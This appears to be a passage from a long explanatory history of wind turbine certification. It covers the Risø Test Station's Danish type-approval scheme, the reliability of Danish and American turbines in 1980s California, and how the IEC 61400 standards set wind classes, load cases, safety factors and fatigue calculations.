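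The power curve helped buyers as well as engineers. Owners complained to the station when their turbines produced less than promised, and the staff had to find out why. One reason was that nobody had properly studied the wind at the site. An independently measured power curve, used with the wind atlas, could help settle such complaints.

If the station was satisfied, it issued a general approval for the type. For a prototype, or when the documentation was incomplete, it issued a certificate limited to one or a few machines. Madsen describes the limited certificate as an opportunity for the manufacturer to prove that the product performed acceptably. The station wanted operating experience before it approved a type, but a manufacturer could hardly find customers, and so gain that experience, without approval. The limited certificate let manufacturers gain experience with a few turbines, which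 kept the damage small if the design turned out to be bad.

Madsen does not mention outright refusals, though they must have been possible. The two visits to Danregn suggest that a maker whose turbine did not meet the requirements would usually get a list of faults to fix and another inspection.

### How breakdowns changed the criteria

The 1979 approvals were based on ordinary engineering judgement. Jensen says he cannot claim that they formed a complete, cohesive system. The station developed such a system with the makers later in the 1980s, often after breakdowns led owners and makers to ask for methods of preventing more.

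| Date | Basis for approval | What lay behind the change |
|---|---|---|
| August 1979 | Ordinary engineering judgement | The new subsidy needed someone to vet turbines |
| Early 1980s | The load paradigm | Makers could not use the researchers' models |
| Mid-1980s | Written recommendations for parts of the design, and first standards work under the Danish Society of Engineers | Breakdowns, and complaints about output |
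| May 1991 | Type approval, with requirements for manufacture, installation, operation and maintenance | Technical problems in the mid-1980s, and a threat to close the station |

Owners reported faults to the maker and then to the station, and the maker and station tried to solve them so that they would not recur. Flemming Rasmussen, one of the station's first researchers, describes trying to explain why something had broken or why a particular turbine vibrated when it should not. He and his colleagues measured loads in turbulent wind, especially on stall-regulated turbines, and used the results in their calculations. Madsen recalls that the researchers learned from one blade failure how to improve their methods for detecting faults.

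This was a slow way to write requirements, since a turbine usually had to break first. But the early manual contained no method for alternating loads, gusts or flutter, and if the Test Station had waited for reliable methods, it would probably have approved nothing for years. Instead, it used large safety margins to allow for what it didn't know, and reduced them as it learned.

The pressure to write things down came partly from outside the laboratory. The researchers wanted to draw up the standards themselves, while the owners and makers asked them to get better at formalising the documents that an approval required. The request is understandable, because even if an engineer's judgement is sound, a maker cannot design to it in advance and an owner cannot check afterwards whether the engineer treated two makes alike.

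Meanwhile, the capacity of the largest commercial turbine in Denmark grew from 55 kilowatts in 1981 to close to 500 ten years later. Rules of thumb from the first generation could not simply carry over to the larger machines, because a blade's weight grows faster than its length and the stresses from that weight grow with it.

### Researcher, adviser and examiner

The same small group did the research, advised the makers and approved their turbines. Jensen ran the approval scheme and also helped develop the load paradigm that designers used. In 1991 Madsen listed the station's work under four headings: research, certification, testing and consultancy.

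The arrangement helped makers solve problems faster. A maker with a cracked blade could take it to people at the station who had seen cracks in other makes and might be able to calculate the cause. The station's results were open, so competitors could learn of the solution too. Contact with the makers also taught the researchers which problems mattered, by keeping them constantly aware of what was not working. Rasmussen considers this the most important thing about the arrangement.

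Henrik Stiesdal, who helped design the Herborg turbine as a student and later became chief technology officer of Siemens Wind Power, says the industry probably gained most from the approval schemes and their coupling with research. He remembers wind research in nearly all other countries as mostly academic, with no real dialogue with industry. Bo Juul Pedersen, of the Danish branch of the manufacturer Goldwind, says the industry began with so little theoretical and experimental knowledge that it depended totally on collaboration with researchers. For firms like Danregn, the laboratory's advice was probably worth as much as the certificate, though modern accreditation rules would generally forbid such advice.

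The objection is that advisers are poor judges of their own advice. An engineer who has suggested a way to strengthen a hub may find it hard to see what is wrong with it, and harder to say so. Another conflict would remain even if different people did the advising and the approving, because the station's mission was to help build up a Danish industry. Madsen later said that there were no serious skirmishes because everybody was working for a joint mission against competitors abroad. But some friction between examiner and maker is normal, and a buyer might reasonably worry if there was none.

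Madsen said in 1991 that the station advised industry only as far as its independence allowed, but he did not say where that limit lay. Jensen regards independence as the group's strength, and Anders Vedel, the chief technology officer of Vestas, also credits its independent organisation. Stiesdal remembers some early conflicts over what the station should focus on, but says the parties settled them amicably. Most of these statements come from a book marking the department's fortieth anniversary, and all of the speakers worked either for the station or for firms that benefited from it. A maker that failed to win approval and went out of business might have remembered things differently.

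The station's funding, published turbine data and pressure from owners were better safeguards than its own restraint. The Energy Agency funded the station, so its engineers did not depend mainly on makers for their wages. If it had approved a bad type as a favour, the results would have shown up in the output figures and fault reports printed in the owners' magazine. Owners also paid for repairs, which gave them good reason to press for stricter approvals. A laboratory that combined the same roles without published figures would have much weaker safeguards.

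The examiners' knowledge also limited which faults they could find. Pedersen says that when gearboxes began to fail in large numbers in the late 1990s, Risø did not have the knowledge to help.

### The threat of closure and a new scheme

In the mid-1980s the wind turbine market came to a standstill, especially in the United States, and turbines in Denmark had technical problems. India Education Diary's *Technical University of Denmark pioneer Danish wind turbine*, a profile of Madsen, reports that soon after he became head of the Test Station, the Ministry of Energy called him to a meeting and told him to close the station. This may have happened slightly later than the mid-1980s, because DTU Wind Energy names Jørgen Christensen as the station's head in 1987.

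Madsen and his colleagues went to the turbine makers for support. Together they worked out a detailed certification scheme, based on standards for the quality and safety of the structure, and started a research programme alongside it. "The certification scheme meant that the test station survived," Madsen says. The people who argued that Denmark needed a stricter scheme therefore had a conflict of interest, because their jobs depended on it, though they may still have been right. The makers also stood to gain, because documented quality made it easier to export.

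Work on the new system began in early 1988, with makers, investors and the authorities in general agreement. Parliament passed the law in 1990, and the system started in May 1991. The old approval had concentrated on the turbine, with spot checks at the factory. The new one also covered the maker's quality assurance and the turbine's installation, operation and maintenance. It was meant for all Danish turbines, including those for export. The Test Station kept a central role, but several other institutes could now take part, including international classification societies, private bodies that had long certified ships.

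By this time the subsidy that had given approval its force was gone, and the power companies had become more important as buyers and gatekeepers. Bloch and colleagues note that the companies already had to connect private turbines to the grid. An agreement that followed a political initiative in 1985 also required them to install 100 megawatts of wind power themselves between 1986 and 1990, at their electricity customers' expense. A second agreement required another 100 megawatts by the end of 1993. The companies had experimented with very large turbines, but they needed reliable machines immediately for these programmes, so they mostly bought commercial models of 100 to 450 kilowatts.

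The state also changed how it supported private owners. Under an act of December 1991, it paid them for the electricity they produced, at a rate that later stood at 27 øre (0.27 kroner) per kilowatt-hour. This subsidy needs less vetting than a grant towards the purchase, because an idle turbine earns nothing. There is still a case for checking safety, because a turbine may produce well for years before it throws a blade.

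Power companies now enforced type approval when they connected turbines to the grid. Rigsrevisionen's *Beretning til statsrevisorerne om statens driftstilskud til vindmøller* (2000), a report by the national audit office on the years from 1995, found that the companies had to see a type approval and a building permit before connecting a turbine. The auditors visited three companies and found that all three checked these papers thoroughly. The same companies had great trouble enforcing the rules on who could own a turbine, because the Energy Agency took until October 2000 to complete the register they needed. Type approval was much easier to enforce because one document covered every turbine of a model, and a clerk without engineering knowledge could ask to see it.

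Approval, at first a condition for a grant, thus became a condition for putting up any turbine. The IEA's *Technical certification scheme for the design, manufacture and installation of wind turbines*, an entry in an energy policy database, gives the scheme's purpose as ensuring that turbines and their foundations meet the rules on safety, energy and quality.

According to DTU Wind Energy, the laboratory's own approvals for turbines in Denmark ended in 1995, although Risø and its successor remained responsible for the scheme until the Energy Agency took it over in 2016. But *Wind Energy and Atmospheric Physics Department annual progress report 1999* (Larsen and Skrumsager, 2000) still lists type approval among Risø's services, under Danish, German and Dutch rules. By then Risø did this work commercially with Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian classification society. The department's income from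 all its market activities, including tests, consultancy and software, rose from 5 million kroner in 1997 to 21 million in 1999. In 1995 the laboratory probably stopped being the state's own approver and became one of several certifiers selling approvals.

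## California in the 1980s: did approval make turbines more reliable?

The Danish record alone cannot show how much approval helped, because owners could get the subsidy only for approved types and had little reason to buy any others. California comes closer to a test because in the 1980s developers there put up Danish turbines in the same mountain passes as American machines that had needed no comparable approval, and both earned the same tax credits. Nemet (2007) puts the state's share of the world market in the 1970s and 1980s above 90 per cent.

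California in the 1980s was not a controlled test of whether approval made turbines more reliable, because nobody assigned turbines to sites at random. A Danish machine might have done well because it had a windier ridge or a better operator.

### Tax credits for spending money

A 1978 federal law required utilities to buy electricity from small independent producers. California's regulator then settled on relatively high prices, guaranteed for ten years, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Wind Energy Developments*. Investors also received federal and state tax credits, which, according to Nemet, rose from a combined 10 per cent of the investment to 50 per cent and fell to zero within about five years.

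The credit depended on what an investor spent, not on what the turbine produced. An investor who pays P, gets back a share s in credits and sells E kilowatt-hours a year at a price p recovers the money after

N = P × (1 − s) / (p × E)

years, ignoring interest and repairs. Suppose that a 65-kilowatt turbine costs 100,000 dollars and on average produces a quarter of its full power, which comes to about 142,000 kilowatt-hours a year. In 1982 a large utility, Southern California Edison, was offering about 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the turbine earns some 10,700 dollars a year. Without a credit the investor waits a little over nine years. With a credit of 50 per cent, a turbine that produces only half as much also pays for itself in a little over nine years, just inside the ten-year contract. A poor turbine with the credit was therefore as good a purchase as a decent one without it.

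The Danish grant also paid part of the purchase price, but only for approved turbine types, while a Californian investor could claim tax credits on almost any machine.

Local permits did not fill the gap. *Wind Energy Development in California* (Perry, Edwards and Gray, 1985), a California Energy Commission staff report, describes each county's requirements. Kern County, which contains the Tehachapi Pass, required towers and blades in an unobtrusive colour, a fence at least five feet high, buried wires, a minimum distance from boundaries and an environmental assessment. Its wind zone had no condition about brakes or blade strength, though the building permit it also required presumably covered the tower. Perry and colleagues also report that some installed turbines had never run, and that the tax authorities were investigating several developers. Miles Barrett, of the wind company Wintec,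 later summed up the mood as "Get them up quick, ask questions later" in the Los Angeles Times article *A Second Wind for Energy Industry*.

### From American machines to Danish ones

Perry and colleagues list the large projects of 1981 to 1984 with the make and number of their turbines. The totals below add up the Danish makes on those lists (Vestas, Micon, Bonus, Nordtank, Windmatic, Riisager and a few others). The 1984 lists date from late that year and include some turbines that developers had only planned.

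| Period | All turbines | Danish makes | Danish share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–82 | 1,289 | 42 | 3% |
| 1983 | 2,493 | 461 | 18% |
| 1984 | 4,687 | About 1,700 | 36% |

In the first two years, one American firm, US Windpower, put up 407 turbines, almost ten times as many as all the Danish makers together. By 1984, Vestas alone had 520 listed. In 1985, European makers shipped more than 2,000 turbines to the United States, most of them Danish, according to Gipe's *European Experience*.

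Estimates of the final Danish share of California's turbines differ because sources give different totals. Gipe and Möllerström count more than 4,600 Danish turbines out of nearly 11,000 in the state by the late 1980s, but *Windfarm update*, a trade magazine notice, gives a total of 13,373 for 1981 to 1985 alone. The Danish share was probably between a third and two-fifths. Worldwide, Danish manufacturers had supplied 45 per cent of wind capacity by 1990, according to Sovacool (2012).

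Price may have played some part, but a contemporary magazine article, *Harvesting the wind*, gives reliability as the developers' reason for turning to Danish turbines. By then they had plenty of bad experience with other machines. Perry and colleagues note that most of the California turbines made by WECS-Tech, an American manufacturer, were inoperable. Nearly 400 other machines used a composite rotor whose blades changed pitch without bearings in the hub, a design that was simple and cheap on paper. Gipe writes in *Failed Dream* that all of them ended as scrap.

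Other machines declined gradually. Four 40-kilowatt Enertech turbines in the Salinas Valley produced 155,000 kilowatt-hours in 1985, or 11 per cent of what they would have produced at full power all year. By 1988 their output had fallen to 45,000, and a year later they no longer appeared in the state's reports, according to Wind-Works' *Mystery Wind Turbines of the Salinas Valley Wind Rush*.

US Windpower is the main exception. It had installed 2,700 turbines by the end of 1986 and eventually ran more than 4,000, most of which were still in service in 2014. Its turbines were light, with the rotor downwind of the tower and blades that pitched along their whole length, so they had little in common with those made by Vestas or Bonus. But the company could raise a great deal of capital, and it ran its own wind farms, so it had to deal with the faults in its own turbines. Other American makers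 were typically small, short of money and new to manufacturing.

### How much the turbines produced

The usual measure of output is the capacity factor:

capacity factor = energy produced in a year / (rated power × 8,760 hours)

California's overall capacity factor was about 13 per cent in 1986, almost the same as in 1985, and 16 per cent for turbines built after 1985, according to *Rashkin reports in preliminary CEC data*, a magazine report of state figures. At 13 per cent, a 65-kilowatt turbine produces about 74,000 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly half of what the investor in the example above had counted on.

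EPRI's *Assessment of wind power station performance and reliability*, a study for the American utilities' research institute, covered fifteen wind stations and twelve turbine models in 1986 and 1987. It cites state statistics according to which the Californian stations produced about 50 per cent of the energy expected. At some stations, blades, gearboxes and yaw systems were already failing from fatigue. The turbines caused only part of the shortfall, because developers could not yet predict the wind at each spot or how much one turbine would reduce the wind reaching the next.

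The subsidy's form probably explains only part of the shortfall. *Investment versus Output Subsidies* (Aldy, Gerarden and Sweeney, 2022) found that wind farms subsidised for investment produced 10 to 12 per cent less than they would have if subsidised for output. That study covered a mature technology, and the loss was presumably larger when investors could also buy untested machines.

Performance then improved quickly. Availability, the share of the time that a turbine is ready to run, rose by half to about 97 per cent by the late 1980s, according to Nemet, which implies about 65 per cent at the start. Some of this rise came from scrapping the worst machines, which raised the average. But Nemet also found that large operators raised their capacity factors in years when they added no new turbines, so they must have been learning to run the ones they had. One simple lesson was to wash dirt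 and dead insects off the blades, after which many turbines produced about 25 per cent more, the Los Angeles Times reported.

These statewide averages mix Danish and American machines, so they don't show how much better the Danish ones ran. Gipe (1995), in *California Projects Show Steady Improvements*, compared the largest operators and found that four of them were converging on about 800 kilowatt-hours a year per square metre of rotor, despite different equipment, terrain and management. One of the four was US Windpower, by then renamed Kenetech. A well-run fleet of American design could therefore match its neighbours on this measure by the mid-1990s, which suggests that the gap between Danish and American machines in the early 1980s came partly from inexperience, not just design.

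### The turbines that governments ordered

Research money did not explain Danish success. Between 1975 and 1988 the US government spent twenty times as much on wind research as Denmark, according to Sovacool. Much of the US money went to Mod, a series of very large turbines managed by NASA and built by firms such as Boeing and General Electric. Germany ordered an even larger turbine, Growian. The table gives running hours from Gipe and Möllerström and includes, for comparison, the turbine at the Tvind school, which the state did not order.

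| Turbine | Country | Power (kW) | Hours run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mod-1 | United States | 2,000 | 0 |
| Growian | Germany | 3,000 | 420 |
| WTS-4 | United States | 4,000 | 7,200 |
| Nibe A | Denmark | 630 | 8,414 |
| Mod-2 (California) | United States | 2,500 | 8,658 |
| Mod-5b | United States | 3,200 | 20,561 |
| Nibe B | Denmark | 630 | 29,400 |
| Tjæreborg | Denmark | 2,000 | 44,000 |
| Tvind | Denmark | 1,000 | 103,000 |

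The Californian Mod-2 was available 37 per cent of the time. The utility that owned it decided that dismantling it would cost too much and demolished it with explosives. For Growian, the veteran designer Ulrich Hütter had recommended an 80-metre rotor and a generator of only 1 megawatt. The contractor, MAN, built a 100-metre rotor and a 3-megawatt generator, then had to ask permission for a shorter tower because no crane could reach the planned height. Growian cost nearly twice its estimate.

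NASA's managers had expected large machines to produce cheaper electricity. But each one needed special parts and servicing equipment, so every fault took a long time to repair, and the turbine earned nothing while it stood still. Commercial wind farms had hundreds of small machines, so the failure of one hardly mattered.

The Danish state turbines did better, and the two at Nibe together cost less than two-thirds as much as the Mod-1, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because the Danish turbines were smaller. They were one-off machines, outside the approval scheme for types sold to private owners, so approval can have had little to do with how well they did. The results probably came from the Gedser tradition and a tight budget.

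### Danish failures

Approval did not prevent serious faults in Denmark. In the winter of 1980 to 1981, more than a year after Risø's first approvals, storms broke a number of the 7.5-metre blades that Økær supplied to several makers. Vestas then decided to make its own. Riisager's design, with struts and small side rotors to turn the nacelle, could not be made much larger and was weak if the nacelle swung round behind the tower. Gipe and Möllerström call the design a dead end, although some Riisager turbines ran in California for three decades.

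The California market disappeared after the federal credits expired at the end of 1985 and the last remaining credits ended the following year. Most American makers collapsed, though US Windpower lasted until 1996. Danish makers had also come to depend on California, and Bonus, which had not overextended itself, was one of the few to escape bankruptcy. Type approval did not protect makers from bankruptcy, even when their turbines were sound. The surviving Danish firms turned back to their home market, where Gipe describes steady growth over the next decade.

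### What historians make of it

Historians have mostly attributed the contrast to how engineers worked. In *Signs of hubris* (1998), a comparison of German, Danish and American turbine design from 1940 to 1990, Matthias Heymann argues that university-trained engineers in Germany and the United States overestimated what theory could do, while Danish craftsmen built on designs that had already worked. *Winds of change* (Nielsen and Heymann, 2012), a later comparison of Denmark and Germany, adds that Danish engineers and technicians communicated much better than their German counterparts.

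In *Bricolage versus breakthrough* (2003), Garud and Karnøe contrast the American attempt to leap ahead of existing technology ("breakthrough") with the Danish approach ("bricolage"), in which many people at once made small improvements to what was at hand. In their account, the Test Station is one contributor among several. In later work, summarised by Gipe and Möllerström, Karnøe gives Risø an important role, especially in testing turbines, and warns that learning from breakdowns becomes less useful as machines grow and each mistake costs more.

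These are careful comparative histories, but they cover only two or three countries, which differed in many ways at once. They were also written after the outcome was known. They can show that an explanation is plausible, but they are much weaker evidence of how much each cause contributed.

### Separating the explanations

The Californian subsidies help explain why bad turbines sold, but not why Danish turbines did better, since every make in the passes earned the same tax credits.

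Simple design is not enough either. Hesse's *Windwerkerei* describes German activists who built low-tech turbines along Danish lines between 1975 and 1990 but were less successful than the Danes. In Pennsylvania, Terry Mehrkam built simple turbines without overspeed protection, as the first Danish builders had. He kept the design after several of them ran too fast, and died trying to stop one. Grove-Nielsen, by contrast, had halted production after two runaways, before Denmark had any approval scheme.

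Weight is a better-supported explanation. Relative to the area their rotors swept, Danish turbines were about twice as heavy as most American ones and three times as heavy as the lightest. Heavier parts carry lower stresses, which greatly reduces fatigue. A common rule for glass fibre is that its fatigue life falls with about the tenth power of the stress, so a blade under 20 per cent less stress lasts roughly nine times as long. But US Windpower's light turbines also lasted, once the company had the money and staff to maintain them. The effect of weight is also hard to separate from that of approval. Risø's early load figures included a large safety margin, which pushed designers towards heavier parts, but many makers came from farm machinery and would probably have built heavily anyway.

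Home demand gave Danish makers time to learn from failures before exporting. Vestas and Bonus were running 55-kilowatt turbines in Denmark by 1981, near enough to repair them and see what had broken. Several American makers sold their early models straight to wind farms. The Scottish firm Howden's experience shows the risk of skipping this stage. Howden had never made wind turbines and did only scattered tests on a somewhat smaller prototype before selling a machine in California with 2.5 times the rotor area of its Danish competitors' turbines. Repairs were extensive and expensive, and Howden left the market. Approval may have reinforced the Danish practice of running turbines at home first, because the Test Station wanted operating experience before it approved a type.

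The effect of the owners' pressure is similarly hard to separate from that of approval. Gipe thinks the owners' association's demand for fail-safe, redundant brakes did more for Danish wind technology than anything else, but the station's engineers checked the brakes before a turbine type could qualify for the subsidy.

The second premise of the argument from precedent, that the Danish order helped, is fairly well supported if it refers to the whole Danish arrangement of makers, owners, subsidies and laboratory, but much less so if it refers to approval alone. Bloch and colleagues credit subsidies tied to Risø's tests, and power companies' duty to connect turbines, for the technical lead that Danish makers took to California. However, the tip brakes and the three-bladed upwind layout were older than the scheme.

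The best evidence for approval may be that Danish turbines apparently had no disasters in California. Gipe and Möllerström stress how durable these turbines were, especially those of Vestas and Bonus, and describe no Danish make whose machines were all scrapped, as the bearingless American ones were. A scheme that mainly kept out the worst designs could explain this, but so could shared blades, since by 1981 twenty makers in four countries were using the same blade design. Some of those makers were German, Dutch and Belgian, and had not developed under the Danish scheme. If their turbines proved as reliable as the Danish ones, the blades would explain more of that reliability than Risø's approval.

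## The IEC 61400 standards: how loads and power came to be measured

Risø's approval had no legal force outside Denmark. In the mid-1980s, manufacturers had to meet different rules when they exported to other European countries, and the United States had no formal standard. American banks therefore had to examine turbine designs themselves before lending money, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *International Agreements on Wind Energy Standards* (2024).

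The IEC set up TC 88, its technical committee for wind turbines, in 1987, according to AltEnergyMag's *Wind power at the forefront of renewables field and growing in importance* (2012). Delegates from ten countries came to its first meeting in 1988. Most were from Europe, including Denmark and the Netherlands, and the others were from the United States, Canada and Japan. Their task was to build an international standard out of the national ones, most of which were still drafts.

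### From national drafts to one standard

The best account of those drafts is a review that Beurskens (1988) wrote for the International Energy Agency's wind programme, published in *Structural Safety*. Between 1980 and 1984, the programme had issued recommendations on how to measure power output, energy cost, fatigue and noise. Structural safety proved so much harder that the programme's experts decided to compare the national drafts before making their own recommendations.

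The drafts differed a great deal. The Canadian one was mainly for vertical-axis turbines, while the Danish and Dutch ones left these out because nobody sold them in those countries. In Germany, only the state of Schleswig-Holstein had rules, for turbines up to 100 kilowatts. Beurskens thought the choice of load cases seemed arbitrary, and noted that proper risk analyses had been done for only a few large turbines.

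According to the review, a safety standard should rest on a consistent philosophy, which requires experience of designing and running the machines. That experience usually exists only once a technology has matured, but makers and authorities need a standard earlier. Most committees had therefore drafted from what they knew about existing turbines and from other fields of engineering. Countries with experienced test stations on their committees could also draw on the results of practical experiments.

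In Denmark, one of these countries, a Danish Engineering Society committee of Risø staff, university specialists and people from industry finished its draft in July 1987. Beurskens thanks ten people for contributing to the review. Three worked at Risø (Peter Hauge Madsen, Sten Frandsen and Per Lundsager, who had measured the Gedser turbine), and a fourth came from the Technical University of Denmark. The review recommended that an international standard adopt the safety factors in the Danish and Dutch documents and combine the two countries' requirements for safety systems. The Danish draft set safety factors of 1.3 for extreme wind forces and 1.0 for fatigue loads. The corresponding factors in the IEC's 2005 edition were 1.35 and 1.0, which suggests some continuity, though engineers in other countries may have arrived at similar figures independently.

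The IEC published the first edition of its design standard, IEC 61400-1, on 15 December 1994 (IEC catalogue entry for *Wind turbine generator systems*, 1994), fifteen years after Risø's first approvals. *Recommendations on standards and regulatory frame* (Nielsen, Sørensen and colleagues, 2022) compares the four editions. The last column below gives the total margin each edition requires against fatigue in welded steel in an ordinary structural part.

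| Edition | Published | Turbulence categories | Fatigue margin on stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | December 1994 | One | 1.44 |
| Second | February 1999 | A, B | 1.27 |
| Third | August 2005 | A, B, C | 1.27 |
| Fourth | February 2019 | A+, A, B, C | 1.25 |

The current version, edition 4.1 of IEC's *Wind energy generation systems* (2025), adds a December 2025 amendment to the fourth edition. TC 88 has 68 published standards, according to iTeh Standards' *IEC/TC 88*.

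European Union countries turned the drafts into enforceable regulations by the mid-1990s. The United States did not, but American lenders used them when deciding whether to finance a project. The IEC does not approve turbines. The U.S. Department of Energy says that designs complying with the standards were significantly more reliable after the late 1990s, but it gives no figures. Californian turbines were already available about 97 per cent of the time by the late 1980s, before any IEC wind standard existed, so the standards can have caused only part of the improvement.

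Today's committees include certifiers, manufacturers, test laboratories, owners and regulators, and can take several years to write a standard. Risø continued to supply experts. In 2005 and 2006 they took part in most of the national and international committees and working groups, with a state grant of 1.74 million kroner, according to Energiforskning.dk's *Certification scheme and standards for wind turbines*. For the fourth edition of the design standard, two academics at Danish universities wrote the background document on safety factors, with contributions from engineers at Vestas and the Spanish maker Gamesa. Manufacturers know more than anyone about how their turbines behave, but they save money if the required safety margins are smaller.

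### Wind classes and the 50-year gust

Manufacturers can't design a separate turbine for every site, so the standard defines a few wind classes. The manufacturer designs for one class, and the buyer checks that the wind at the site is no harsher than that class. The main parameter is the reference speed, V_ref, which is the ten-minute average wind speed at hub height that a site should exceed only once in 50 years on average.

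| Class | Reference speed (m/s) | Yearly average speed (m/s) | 50-year gust (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 50 | 10 | 70 |
| II | 42.5 | 8.5 | 59.5 |
| III | 37.5 | 7.5 | 52.5 |

A designer who needs other values can use a special class, S, and state them. The last column is the strongest three-second gust expected in 50 years, which the standard sets at 1.4 times the reference speed:

V_gust = 1.4 × V_ref

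The pressure of the wind rises with the square of its speed, so a designer for class I has to allow for much more force than one for class III:

- Class I: ½ × 1.225 × 70² ≈ 3,000 pascals
- Class III: ½ × 1.225 × 52.5² ≈ 1,690 pascals

The class I gust is a third faster than the class III gust, but its pressure is 1.78 times as high. The force on the parked blade from the earlier Risø example, 5 metres long and half a metre wide, would be about 9,750 newtons in class I and 5,490 in class III. On a calm site, a maker can use the lower load to save material or to fit longer blades that catch more of the weaker wind.

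A 50-year wind has a 2 per cent chance of occurring in any year, so a turbine has about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.98²⁵) of experiencing at least one in 25 years. It should survive such a storm without damage.

Turbulence is a separate property of the site. Two sites with the same average wind may differ greatly in how much the speed fluctuates, and fluctuations cause fatigue. The standard describes them by the standard deviation of the wind speed within ten minutes, σ₁, which the designer calculates as

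σ₁ = I_ref × (0.75 × V_hub + 5.6)

where V_hub is the average speed at the hub and I_ref depends on the category: 0.16 for category A, 0.14 for B and 0.12 for C. At 10 metres per second in category B, σ₁ is 1.8 metres per second, or 18 per cent of the average. The formula deliberately gives a high value, which the turbulence on such a site should exceed only a tenth of the time. A turbine labelled "IIB" is thus one designed for the speeds of class II and the turbulence of category B.

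The classes were based on ordinary storms. *Gusts and Shear Within Hurricane Eyewalls Can Exceed Offshore Wind-Turbine Design Standards* (2016) simulated hurricanes and found average winds, gusts and shifts in wind direction that exceeded the class I criteria. The standard also assumes that the 50-year wind is five times the yearly average. *Reviewing methods and assumptions for high-resolution large-scale onshore wind energy potential assessments* (2021) reports ratios well above five, measured at 205 towers on the Chinese coast, where typhoons cause the extreme winds. The fourth edition added provisions for tropical cyclones and very high turbulence.

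### Load cases

A wind class describes what the weather can do to a turbine. The designer must also consider what the turbine is doing at the time. Beurskens had recommended defining each load case as a combination of an operating mode, normal or faulty, and an external condition, and the IEC's design load cases follow much the same pattern. The clearest public example of a full set is Hansen, Thomsen and colleagues (2015), in *Design Load Basis for onshore turbines*, which DTU researchers prepared from the third edition. A few of its cases give the flavour:

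| Case | Situation | Load factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Normal production in ordinary turbulence, for fatigue | 1.0 |
| 1.3 | Production in extreme turbulence | 1.35 |
| 2.1 | The grid fails during production | 1.35 |
| 2.2 | A fault turns all the blades towards full power | 1.1 |
| 6.1 | Parked in the 50-year wind | 1.35 |
| 6.2 | Parked in the 50-year wind with no grid power | 1.1 |
| 8.1 | Maintenance | 1.5 |

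Case 2.1 simulates a grid failure like the one that began the accident at Havøygavlen. The engineer runs an aeroelastic model of the turbine in artificial turbulent wind and records the forces throughout. After ten seconds the generator's torque drops to zero, the rotor speeds up, and the controller's overspeed protection has to shut the turbine down. Hansen and colleagues repeat this for every combination of 12 wind speeds from 4 to 26 metres per second, three angles between the rotor and the wind, and four random winds, which makes 144 runs. For each wind speed, they take the highest load on a part from each of the 12 runs and average the six largest.

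The full set is 1,880 simulations, totalling 259 hours of simulated time. Danish manufacturers could not run simulations like these in the early 1980s, but by 2005 the standard relied on them.

In case 6.2, unlike 6.1, the turbine has no power to turn its nacelle, so the wind may strike it from any side. Case 6.2 has a lower safety factor because a grid failure during a 50-year storm is already unlikely.

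The list does not contain every combination, and a designer could never finish one that did. Beurskens found that both the Danish and the Dutch drafts left out extreme weather combined with a failed turbine. Hansen and colleagues simulate a grid failure and a pitch fault separately, but not the Havøygavlen accident, in which the grid failed while all three blades were unable to pitch, though they do tell users to add cases for the faults of particular turbines. Leaving out double faults is reasonable only if the faults are independent. At Havøygavlen they were not, because the batteries were weak and the pitch drives therefore depended on the grid. The control system chapter in edition 4.1 includes a section on independence and common-cause failures.

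The treatment of gusts has also changed. The 1999 edition defined them as events with a set shape and size. In 2005 the IEC put more weight on random turbulence, from which designers estimate statistically the greatest load in 50 years. *Bayesian spline method for assessing extreme loads on wind turbines* (2014) reports a comparison in which the later method gave higher estimates for some loads, such as how far the blade tips bend. But the later method requires a long extrapolation. Fifty years contain about 2.6 million ten-minute periods, and Hansen and colleagues simulate 216 of them for this purpose, or 36 hours. The result therefore depends heavily on the curve the engineer fits to the largest loads.

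### Safety factors

Simulations give the expected load, and some allowance must be made for errors. The standard uses partial safety factors, which apply separate margins to the load and to the strength:

γ_f × L ≤ R / γ_m

L is the calculated load, R is the strength that 95 per cent of specimens exceed, and each γ is a safety factor. If the greatest bending moment at the foot of a tower is 1,000 kilonewton-metres, the tower needs a strength of at least 1,485 kilonewton-metres with a load factor of 1.35 and a material factor of 1.1.

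The first editions took these factors mainly from experience and from standards in other fields. For the fourth edition, Sørensen and Toft (*Safety Factors*, 2014) calculated them from an acceptable risk. They described every uncertain quantity (the wind, the drag on the blades, the strength of the steel, the error in the calculation) by a probability distribution. For a part that only just met the formula above, they calculated the chance that the load would exceed the part's strength, and adjusted the factors until this chance matched a target.

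Sørensen and Toft's target was an annual failure probability of 5 in 10,000, or about 1.2 per cent over 25 years for a turbine designed exactly to the limit. European building codes aim for about one in a million per year under extreme loads. Sørensen and Toft accept a higher risk for turbines because they assume that a failure costs only money, that the owner will replace the turbine, and that extra material is expensive relative to the safety it adds. They also note that many turbines stand on sites with milder conditions than their class allows for. They warn that the probabilities are notional and leave out human error, so the figures are not predictions of how many turbines will collapse. The assumption that nobody gets hurt is sensible for a turbine in a field, but it would need to be reconsidered for one beside a road.

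### Fatigue

Designers treat fatigue as an account that fills up. Test pieces of steel show how many cycles N the material survives at each range of stress S:

N = K × S^(−m)

For welded steel, m is commonly between 3 and 5. Miner's rule then adds up the share of life that each kind of cycle uses:

D = Σ (n / N)

where n is the number of cycles that occur, and the part fails when D reaches 1. Suppose that a weld goes through a million small cycles a year, of which it could survive 40 million, and a thousand large ones, of which it could survive 100,000. The small cycles use up 0.025 of its life each year and the large ones 0.01, so it lasts about 29 years. The large cycles are a thousand times rarer but do nearly a third of the damage.

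Because of this, designers have to count rare events. Hansen and colleagues simulate three hours of normal running at each wind speed, count the load cycles, and scale them up by how often that speed occurs in the turbine's lifetime. They add 1,000 starts a year in light wind, 50 at the wind speed where the turbine reaches full power, and 50 at the speed where it shuts down, along with an equal number of stops. They also add 50 hours a year of running badly misaligned with the wind.

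The safety factor for fatigue applies to stress, so its effect on life is much larger. With a Wöhler exponent m of 4, a factor of 1.25 on stress corresponds to a factor of 1.25⁴, or about 2.4, on life.

For this calculation, designers traditionally used the high turbulence value from the formula above, which adds some hidden safety. The fourth edition also allows them to use the full range of turbulence, from calm to rough, which doubles the calculated life. Nielsen and colleagues estimated that a steel tower designed to last 25 years would have about a 0.03 per cent chance of failing in its last year if designed with the high value, and about 0.2 per cent if designed with the full range. The target is 0.05 per cent. They say that the IEC introduced the option without explicitly considering its effect on reliability, and that people in the industry disagree about whether designers may use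 it without raising the safety factor.

### Measuring a power curve

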